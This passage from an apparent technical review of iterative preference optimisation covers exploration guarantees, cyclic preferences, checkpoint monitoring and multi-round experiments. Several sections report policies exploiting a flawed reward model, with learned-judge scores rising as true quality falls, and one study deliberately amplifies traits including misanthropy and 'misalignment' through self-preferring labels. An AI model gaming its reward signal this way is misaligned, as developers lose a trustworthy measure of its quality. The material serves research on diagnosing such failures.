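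Xie and colleagues prove that XPO reaches a near-optimal policy even if the starting model has poor coverage. The guarantee depends on how hard the policy class is to explore. If the policy could set the probability of every text independently, XPO's exploration bonus could push it towards any of countless unseen texts, most of them nonsense. Judgments of some responses must therefore also provide information about others. In a preliminary experiment, XPO matched DPO variants with passive or heuristic exploration while using significantly less preference data.

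### Exploring the preference game

The XPO analysis relies on scores, so it does not apply to general preferences. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* shows that rare responses are also a problem for INPO, which fits mirror-descent steps by regression on fresh pairs. In the paper's example, A always beats B, B always beats C, and A ties with C. The reference policy gives A and C a probability of e^(−1/(4τ)) each and returns B otherwise. These preferences contain no cycle, so rotation does not cause the failure.

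As long as every sample is B, INPO's loss is constant and the policy can stay where it started. At τ = 0.02, there is at least a 90% chance that INPO learns nothing from its first 6,700 pairs. The starting policy's regularised duality gap is about 0.5, because always returning A would beat it almost every time, with a regularisation penalty of only 1/4.

ENPO, the theoretical remedy, adds a term that rewards the new policy for keeping the current policy's recent responses likely. This term has the opposite sign to XPO's bonus and keeps each step small. ENPO also trains a second policy, the explorer, to produce the responses on which the current policy could still differ most from some rival policy that the data have not ruled out. Each pair combines a response from the explorer with one from an earlier policy.

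Under ENPO's theorem, the duality gap of the best policy in a run of T rounds falls roughly as 1/(τ²√T), multiplied by a measure of how hard the policy class is to explore. The theorem replaces the exponential dependence on 1/τ with a polynomial one and allows cyclic preferences. It assumes a finite policy class that contains the ideal mirror-descent updates, and the developer still has to find out which policy is best. It also requires about t³ verdicts in round t, because each round re-estimates the win rates of all stored responses. A hundred rounds would take about 26 million verdicts. A variant called BENPO reduces the average gap to about log T/(τT), but it needs an explicit preference model, an exact equilibrium solver and a search over all responses.

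DENPO, the version for language models, has no such guarantee. It replaces ENPO's search for an explorer with a DPO-style loss on stored responses, where the winner is whichever response's log-probability rose more in the latest update. This moves the explorer further in the direction the policy has just moved. In the example with A, B and C, nothing favours A until it is sampled, so DENPO would take as long as INPO to sample it.

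### The DENPO experiment

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds of 20,000 prompts, with three runs per setting. They tried four step sizes for INPO and DENPO but report one setting for XPO. The table gives the average score and standard deviation across runs.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.6 | 36.4 |
| XPO | 40.8 ± 0.6 | 45.3 ± 2.6 |
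| INPO, default step | 45.8 ± 0.5 | 50.8 ± 1.9 |
| INPO, step 8 times larger | 26.8 ± 1.6 | 17.7 ± 5.4 |
| DENPO, default step | 44.3 ± 0.8 | 50.7 ± 2.1 |
| DENPO, step 8 times larger | 47.9 ± 1.5 | 55.1 ± 2.2 |

The larger-step runs also used a penalty four times weaker. DENPO did no better than INPO at the default step and did better only at large steps, where INPO did worse than the starting model. This suggests that the stabilising term matters at least as much as exploration, but the comparison does not separate their effects.

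DENPO used 320,000 pairwise verdicts over two rounds with the large step and scored 53.0 on Arena-Hard, while INPO used 600,000 over three rounds and scored 50.8. But DENPO took more computing time, about 16 GPU-hours per round against 7 for INPO. To match the total computing time, the researchers continued one INPO run to six rounds. Its best checkpoint scored 51.8 on Arena-Hard and its final checkpoint scored 33.8, against 54.0 for DENPO after three rounds.

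The experiment is a weak test of the theory. INPO's default penalty was τ = 0.0025, for which the worst-case argument would require on the order of e^100 samples. INPO nevertheless improved substantially within one round, evidently because an instruction-tuned model writes good responses often enough to learn from them. The training labels also came from Skywork-Reward-V2, which scores each response separately, so the training preferences contained no cycles.

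### Cyclic preferences described by features

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, study preferences of the form

p(y ≻ y') = σ( φ(y)ᵀ Θ φ(y') )

where φ(y) is a known feature vector of length d and Θ is an unknown matrix with Θᵀ = −Θ. The form resembles the General Preference Model, except that the features are given in advance. With three responses and one feature for each, Θ is simply the table of log-odds, so the model can represent the lopsided cycle exactly.

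Suppose that a developer estimates Θ and plays the regularised equilibrium of the estimated game. Lee and colleagues prove that the policy's duality gap in the true game is at most proportional to the square of the estimation error, so halving the error cuts the bound to a quarter. (They count one player's gain, which is half the gap as defined earlier, but this does not affect the rates.) Let X be the gap, e the estimation error and D the distance between the policy and its best reply. A policy always ties with itself, whatever Θ is, so an error in Θ matters only to the extent that the best reply differs from the policy. This makes X at most about D × e, plus a term of order e². The penalty limits how far the best reply can be from the policy, so D is at most √(2X/τ). Combining the two bounds shows that X is at most of order e²/τ. Without a penalty, the argument gives only a weaker bound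 of order e. The proof works for any strongly convex penalty, not just KL divergence.

They apply the result to two algorithms, and both need an exploration policy whose responses vary in every feature direction. Let c_min be the smallest variance in any direction, measured around zero, which can never exceed 1/d. In greedy sampling, one response comes from the equilibrium of the current estimate and the other from the exploration policy. After T comparisons, the total of the gaps is at most about

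d⁴ (log T)² / (τ c_min), or d² √T log T / √c_min if that is smaller

The other algorithm explores first, then commits to one policy. Its total grows like √(rT/τ) / c_min², where Θ has rank at most 2r. This growth is better when there are many features but the preferences have a simple structure.

An earlier analysis of greedy sampling needs no exploration policy, but Lee and colleagues point out that its bound contains a factor of e^(9/τ), about 10³⁹ at τ = 0.1. Removing that factor is a real improvement, though the bound for greedy sampling still requires billions of comparisons to guarantee an average gap of 0.1 with ten features, c_min = 0.1 and τ = 0.1. Lee and colleagues suggest that practitioners could get a diverse exploration policy by sampling at several temperatures or from several models. Their algorithms also have to solve for the equilibrium over all possible responses, which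 nobody can do exactly for text.

### Which guarantees allow cycles

The table includes the earlier result from Tiapkin and colleagues because it is the only one here that covers online IPO's own update.

| Guarantee | Allows cyclic preferences? | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy DPO | no, Bradley-Terry only | first batch larger than the coverage coefficient |
| XPO | no, Bradley-Terry only | a policy class that is feasible to explore |
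| ENPO | yes | an optimised explorer and about t³ verdicts in round t |
| BENPO | yes | a preference model and an equilibrium solver |
| Greedy sampling (Lee and colleagues) | yes, if the bilinear model holds | an exploration policy and an equilibrium solver |
| Self-play gradient (Tiapkin and colleagues) | yes | a strong penalty and growing batches |

The proof for on-policy DPO fails when preferences form a cycle because it needs a fixed target for the rounds to approach. Without Bradley-Terry scores, the optimum of the DPO loss depends on which policy supplied the pairs, so the target moves every round. The algorithm is repeated DPO with a fixed reference, which oscillates on the even cycle at the experiments' settings of τ = 0.1 and τ = 0.05. Extra data cannot fix this, because larger batches would only make each round follow the oscillation more precisely.

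## Monitoring a run as it grows longer

Nobody can compute the equilibrium of a real preference game, so a developer has to judge a long run from samples. The training loss is a poor guide, because online IPO's loss can rise while the policy approaches its fixed point. Most of the tests below need saved weights from every round, including the starting model. (The calculations in this section that name no source follow from the definitions and do not come from the literature.)

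### Win rates between checkpoints

Most studies report a win rate against one fixed baseline, usually the starting model. This takes few verdicts and makes rounds easy to compare, but it measures performance against only one opponent, which can be badly misleading when preferences are cyclic. As an example, the table gives each policy's win rates in the earlier run on the even cycle, which starts from a policy that always returns response 1 and solves IPO exactly each round at τ = 0.1.

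| Policy | against the start | against round 1 | against round 2 | against round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 78% | – | – | – |
| Round 2 | 24% | 75% | – | – |
| Round 3 | 48% | 26% | 73% | – |
| Round 4 | 77% | 49% | 28% | 72% |

The full table shows that the policies cycle. Round 3 beats round 2 and round 2 beats round 1, but round 3 loses to round 1. By round 4 the policy is almost back where it was in round 1, so those two tie. The first column alone looks like a run that peaks at once, crashes and recovers. Comparing each policy only with its predecessor would show steady progress, with win rates between 72% and 78%. Using an even mixture of the three responses as the baseline could have hidden all of this, because each of these policies wins exactly half its comparisons with that mixture.

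The direct test for cycling is therefore to compare every checkpoint with every other, using the judge that labelled the training data. Ten checkpoints make 45 matches. With 1,000 prompts per match, the standard error of each win rate is about 1.6 percentage points, and judging each pair of responses in both orders takes 90,000 verdicts. Three equally good checkpoints appear to form a cycle a quarter of the time by chance, so a cycle should be treated as real only if all three win rates are clearly above 50% and it reappears on fresh prompts.

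Averaging over prompts can also hide a cycle. Suppose the policy rotates as in the table on one prompt in ten, while on the other nine the round 3 policy beats the round 1 policy 60% of the time. Round 3 then wins 57% overall, and the checkpoints appear to form a ranking. It helps to build a separate table for each group of prompts, starting with prompts where the judge's preferences contain cycles.

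### Training an opponent

A checkpoint table contains only the opponents that the run happened to produce. A harder test trains a new one:

1. Freeze the checkpoint.
2. Train a copy of it with the training judge, rewarding each response that beats a response from the frozen model.
3. Measure the copy's win rate on prompts outside its training set.

The copy trains against a frozen checkpoint, so there is no moving opponent to cause rotation. If the copy beats the checkpoint with probability w, the checkpoint's duality gap is at least 2w − 1.

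Online IPO aims at the regularised game, where the copy also has to pay for moving away from the reference. Its gain there is

w − 1/2 − τ [ KL(copy ‖ π_ref) − KL(checkpoint ‖ π_ref) ]

At τ = 0.1, a copy that beats the checkpoint 60% of the time, but whose KL divergence from the reference is 2 higher, has a gain of −0.1, so its wins are not evidence that online IPO has failed to converge. A copy that fails to win doesn't prove convergence either, since its training may have missed a good reply to the checkpoint.

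### Measuring the responses themselves

Developers can detect some problems from the policy's own samples, which are enough to estimate its KL divergence from the reference. In a run that refreshes its reference, they should measure divergence from the original model, since divergence from the current reference returns to zero every round. Comparing this divergence with gains in quality shows how much the policy drifted to achieve each gain, though a growing divergence is not a fault in itself.

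Entropy, the average of −log π(y) over the policy's samples, measures how varied the responses are. It falls when responses get shorter, even if each token is as unpredictable as before, so a per-token version is also useful. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, use the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. They sample five responses per prompt, average the negative log-probability per token and take the exponential. Neither measure distinguishes varied ideas from varied phrasings of one idea. Entropy also does not detect rotation. In the run above, every policy puts about 90% or more of its probability on one response, so entropy stays low while the most likely response keeps changing.

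Response length and sentence length take almost no effort to track, and they reveal judges' common bias toward long answers. A coherence score from a language model detects text that has stopped making sense, but it can miss a narrowing of style.

The log-probabilities of the winning and losing responses deserve separate curves, because DPO trains only the gap between them. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, show that one small DPO step changes the winner's probability in proportion to

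‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l

where g_w and g_l are the gradients of the winner's and the loser's log-probabilities. If the loser's gradient is longer and points in a similar direction, the winner becomes less likely even though the gap widens. They argue that the lost probability flows mainly to the response that the model already found most likely. The fact that probabilities add up to 1 guarantees only that some other response gains.

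In one test, researchers sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12" from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained it on five correct and five incorrect ones, leaving out the model's most likely answer. DPO made the correct answers more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, but it also raised the probability of the omitted answer. Online training offers some protection against this, because a very likely answer soon appears in fresh samples and is judged. The risk is greater when a run trains for a long time on each batch of responses.

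### Telling the causes apart

A win rate can rise and then fall because the policy is rotating around an equilibrium, collapsing onto one response or exploiting a flawed judge, and each of these needs a different remedy.

| Test | Rotation | Collapse | Exploited judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| All checkpoints compared, training judge | some earlier policies beat later ones, in a loop | later policies win or tie | later policies win |
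| Same responses, independent judge | a loop, if this judge shares the cyclic preferences | depends on whether the favourite is good | earlier policies win |
| Many samples per prompt | the favourite changes and later returns | the same favourite in every round | varied answers that share a feature, such as length |

The training judge's table should come first. If that judge ranks the checkpoints in order, with the latest on top, rotation does not explain a fall on an outside benchmark. Giving the same responses to a judge not used in training then tests for exploitation of the training judge. This second judge should come from a different model family, because related judges often share biases.

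Detecting collapse requires sampling the same prompt repeatedly and comparing the samples from different rounds. Identical answers to a factual question aren't necessarily a sign of collapse, since the repeated answer may be correct.

The causes can also combine. A policy may collapse onto a phrase because the judge overrates that phrase, in which case the remedy is a better judge, and a stronger penalty would only slow the collapse. If the training judge ranks the newest policy below all earlier ones, none of the three explanations fits well, and noisy labels or an unstable optimiser is a more likely cause.

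### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation can occur without multiple rounds. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Rafailov and others found it in a 2024 scaling study of DPO, IPO and SLiC trained on fixed datasets. Quality improved up to a certain KL divergence from the starting model and then declined, often more clearly in smaller models. Penalising length did not remove the problem.

Nguyen and colleagues saw the same pattern when training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to summarise posts. With a weak penalty, most methods they tested peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then got worse as the divergence grew. Since the data and the target stayed fixed, rotation cannot explain the decline.

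Their importance weights favour pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. As the policy moves away from the dataset, the weights and updates shrink, which delays the problem by stopping training early. In the summarisation runs with a weak penalty, the square root of the KL divergence levelled off at about 5.5, without a validation set to choose the stopping point.

Their results on Anthropic's dialogue data show why a second judge is necessary. The table gives win rates against the dataset's preferred responses, as judged by a reward model trained on preference data and by GPT-4.

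| Method | Reward model | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% |
| DPO with an added imitation loss | 81.5% | 66.5% |
| DPO with a length penalty | 83.9% | 58.0% |
| DPO with a stronger (χ²) divergence penalty | 81.3% | 67.2% |
| DPO with importance weights | 84.6% | 74.0% |

The reward model's scores differ by at most 3.3 points, while GPT-4's differ by 16. The length-penalised model came second with one judge and last with the other. The table doesn't show which judge is right, but a developer who looked only at the first column would not know the judges disagreed.

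In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treated a large NVIDIA reward model as the true judge, using it to label the data and score every policy. They then trained a second reward model on the labelled pairs, as a developer with only human comparisons would have to do, and ran online training against it. The learned judge's scores kept rising while the true judge's scores fell. Starting from an 8-billion-parameter model, the best online method won 57% of comparisons with the starting model when it trained on the learned judge and 79% when it trained on the true one. At 70 billion parameters, the figures were 53% and 86%.

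### A variant that crashed

Reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO) is a family of losses that includes both DPO and IPO. DPO's labels record only which response won, whereas RPO also uses how much the rewards differ. It fits the gaps between the policy's implied scores to the gaps between a reward model's scores, using either a squared distance or a KL divergence between the choice probabilities that the scores imply.

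Sun and colleagues ran both versions online with four responses per prompt. With the 70B model, several runs of the squared version crashed partway through. Every KL run improved steadily, and reward grew faster and divergence from the reference grew more slowly than in the squared runs. The best KL run won 85.7% of comparisons with the starting model, and the best squared run won 78.5%.

This may be because the gradient in the squared version weights each response by the error in its score, which has no upper limit, while the gradient in the KL version weights it by the difference between two probabilities, which always lies between −1 and 1.

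IPO uses a squared loss with a fixed target, so its weight on a pair keeps growing as the gap moves away from the target, whereas DPO's weight has an upper limit. It is therefore sensible to log the gradient size and the largest gap in each batch for online IPO. A crash caused by growing gradients happens within a round, so checkpoints saved at the end of each round may come too late.

### Two to six rounds

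Several studies trained for a few rounds and reported a score after each one. In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested iterative DPO on conversations in which users had complained about an answer. The current model wrote both responses in each pair, and the winner was the one whose prompt included the complaint and an instruction to improve. In *ImProver 2*, Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite proofs in Lean, a language whose software checks proofs. A rewrite had to pass the check and improve a metric, such as modularity (the number of useful independent subproofs). The loss combined DPO with an imitation term, and each round mixed old samples with new ones. The table compares these runs with those of Fu and Xue and of Sun and colleagues.

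| Run | Source of labels | Reference or starting point | Measure | Score after each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B, 4,000 pairs | the prompt each response saw | frozen reference model | WildBench score (55.1 before training) | 51.8, 56.6 |
| The same with 11,000 pairs | the same | the same | the same | 52.3, 51.4 |
| Fu and Xue, Llama 3.2-3B, 10% of labels reversed | reward model | previous policy | win rate against the start | 56.8, 61.5, 59.7 |
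| The same with no labels reversed | reward model | previous policy | the same | 58.2, 62.0, 63.9 |
| Sun and colleagues, Llama 3 70B, online KL version | reward model | previous policy | win rate against the start | 85.7, 88.3, 90.1 |
| Ahuja and colleagues, 7B model | proof checker and metric | training continues from the previous model | gain in modularity | 0.062, 0.134, 0.143, 0.096 |

Most of the gains come in the first two or three rounds, and after that the runs diverge. On-policy DPO's gains also shrank over successive rounds, and the six-round INPO run ended far below its best checkpoint.

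The two runs of Fu and Xue differ only in the reversed labels, so the noise probably turned the third round from a gain into a loss. Random reversals cannot create a cycle, because flipping a fraction f < 1/2 of the labels changes a preference of p to f + (1 − 2f)p, which stays on the same side of 1/2. The labelling reward model also gave the third policy a lower score than the second (0.589 against 0.621), so the policy was not exploiting that model. Fu and Xue describe unstable curves of this sort as oscillation, but one rise and one fall over three rounds is different from rotation around an equilibrium.

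The merged reference kept the run improving. Averaging the past policies' parameters was enough to prevent the decline, with win rates of 62.4% in round two and 63.7% in round three, but learned merging weights did better. With clean labels, learned weights reached 70.8% in round three, compared with 63.9% for ordinary iterative DPO, so merging must do more than cancel noise. Merging made little difference when at least half the labels were wrong.

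In Sun and colleagues' runs, both offline and online training improved in every round. Offline training reached 75.9%, 85.2% and 90.3%, closing its gap to online training by the third round. Replacing the reference each round weakens the total penalty, which here let the policy gain reward. But the same reward model supplied the labels and measured the results, with no independent check. The runs are good evidence that repeated training with a refreshed reference can keep improving a fixed score for three rounds. They are much weaker evidence about quality and, since the reward model scores each response separately, no evidence about cycles.

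Ahuja and colleagues interpret their decline as saturation rather than instability. They think the model had learned the most common and useful rewrites by the third round, and that later rounds offered narrower and noisier examples. But saturation alone would produce a plateau, whereas the modularity gain fell by a third. On another metric, the number of named theorems that a proof depends on, the share of rewrites that passed the check fell from 75% before training to 37% after the third round. They attribute this to riskier edits, which bring larger gains when they succeed. A proof checker is very hard to fool about correctness, so a flawed judge is unlikely to explain those failures.

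Wang and colleagues found that the same method improved the 14B model in its second round with 4,000 pairs but made it slightly worse with 11,000. The choice of benchmark also affected the result. With their own method, which replaces the losing response with the one users had complained about, the 14B model's WildBench score in the larger setting rose from 57.3 to 58.3 between rounds, while its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 48.6% to 45.3%. Small benchmarks can be too noisy to show a trend. In an initial experiment, Sun and colleagues found that reward rose clearly during training while the model's MT-Bench score fluctuated.

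### When the newest model always wins

Roe and colleagues studied whether a model that repeatedly trains on its own outputs exaggerates its quirks. For the DPO experiments, they gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct one of four traits: "lucky" (superstitious optimism), "bliss" (a mystical, effusive tone), misanthropy or misalignment. In the first cycle, the model trained on 100 pairs in which the winner displayed the trait and the loser came from the initial model. In each later cycle, it trained on 40 to 160 new pairs, with winners written by the latest model and losers by the initial model.

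The experiment compared a continual version, in which each cycle started from the previous cycle's model and used it as the reference, with a restart version that used the initial model for both. The values of τ ranged from 0.025 to 0.4. GPT-4o-mini rated the strength of the trait and the coherence of the text out of 100, using twelve prompts per trait.

Continual training strengthened bliss a lot over the cycles, misanthropy moderately and misalignment barely. The lucky trait grew in every run with at least 80 pairs per cycle, and in some runs it reached an extreme level and stayed there. Switching to losing responses from the model two cycles earlier made little difference.

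The coherence score stayed high in most of these runs, and the branching factor rose along with the trait, so the model was not collapsing onto a single response. But in the most closely examined example, sentences were much shorter by the fourth cycle and the replies had become strings of brief reassurances, which the coherence score largely failed to reflect. In three lucky runs that combined many pairs with a weak penalty, coherence dropped sharply, and so did the branching factor after the second or third cycle.

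Restarting from the initial model mostly prevented the growth. In one exception, a run with a constant learning rate and a large dataset in each cycle, the trait grew at first but stopped growing after the second cycle. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own outputs also rarely strengthened a trait. When models trained on documents they had written themselves, a trait grew stronger in 12 of 270 runs. Training on its own text is therefore not enough to make a model exaggerate a trait reliably, and the preference labels drive the growth.

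Those labels did not reflect a real preference, because no judge compared the responses and the newest model won every time. Roe and colleagues present this as a simplified picture of users who always like the latest version best. Real users would probably stop preferring superstitious advice at some point, and their labels would then steer the model away from it. The study shows how far a model can drift when the labels never correct it, but not how far it would drift with an ordinary judge.

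A short calculation suggests why restarting helped. If the winner always comes from π_t and the loser from the initial model π_0, the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with the score

r(y) = log( π_t(y) / π_0(y) )

A response therefore scores highly if the current model is more likely to write it than the initial model was. With DPO solved exactly on these labels, each cycle multiplies the log-ratio of those two probabilities, up to a constant, by 1 + 1/τ in the continual version and by 1/τ in the restart version. At τ = 0.1, the factors are 11 and 10, so both versions should greatly exaggerate the trait.

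The restart runs stayed flat because they were far from the exact solution. Each cycle started from the initial model and made one pass over at most 160 pairs at a low learning rate, so the model moved only a short distance. In the continual runs, these short moves added up. This explanation also fits the exception, in which each cycle had more data and a higher average learning rate. Restarting therefore works mainly by limiting the total amount of training, and a developer who trains each cycle for much longer can't rely on it to keep runs flat.

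### Runs longer than five rounds

Among these studies, the longest language-model runs with real preference labels are the six-round runs of DNO and INPO. *PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) went further in robotics, steering a pretrained robot model in simulation for up to ten rounds and selecting the preferred 40% of 40 attempts in each round. When the preference was for speed, the robot became 25% to 38% faster. In most experiments, success rates stayed above 90% in the early rounds, which produced about half of the total change, but more aggressive steering cut them by 20% to 30%. The method is not DPO, and preferences based on speed or height cannot form a cycle, but the result shows a general risk of long runs. The preferred quantity can keep improving while something the preference leaves out gets worse.

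None of these studies reports cycling in a language model. The clearest example of rotation in a neural network is still SPO's simulated walking robot. The closest test in a language model is the three-colour experiment by Maura-Rivero and colleagues, who did not report any rotation.

The lack of reported cycling is weak evidence that language models do not cycle, because the runs are short. The earlier rotation formula for the even cycle gives the length of a full turn near the uniform mixture, assuming that the reference is fully refreshed and every round is solved exactly.

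| τ | Rounds per turn, repeated IPO | Rounds per turn, repeated DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 4.4 |

A three-round run cannot go once around the cycle under any of these settings. Real runs would need even more rounds, because each round moves the policy only part of the way to the exact solution. Many of the runs also took their labels from reward models that score each response, so the preferences had no cycle for the policy to follow.

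A proper test for cycling in a language model would use a pairwise judge and prompts on which repeated verdicts have already confirmed preference cycles. It would replace the reference every round, run for at least twenty rounds and save every checkpoint. The control would be a second run with the same judge and a fixed reference, with τ above 0.5 for IPO, because exact rounds must then converge whatever the preferences. If only the first run produced a loop in the checkpoint table, that would be direct evidence of cycling.
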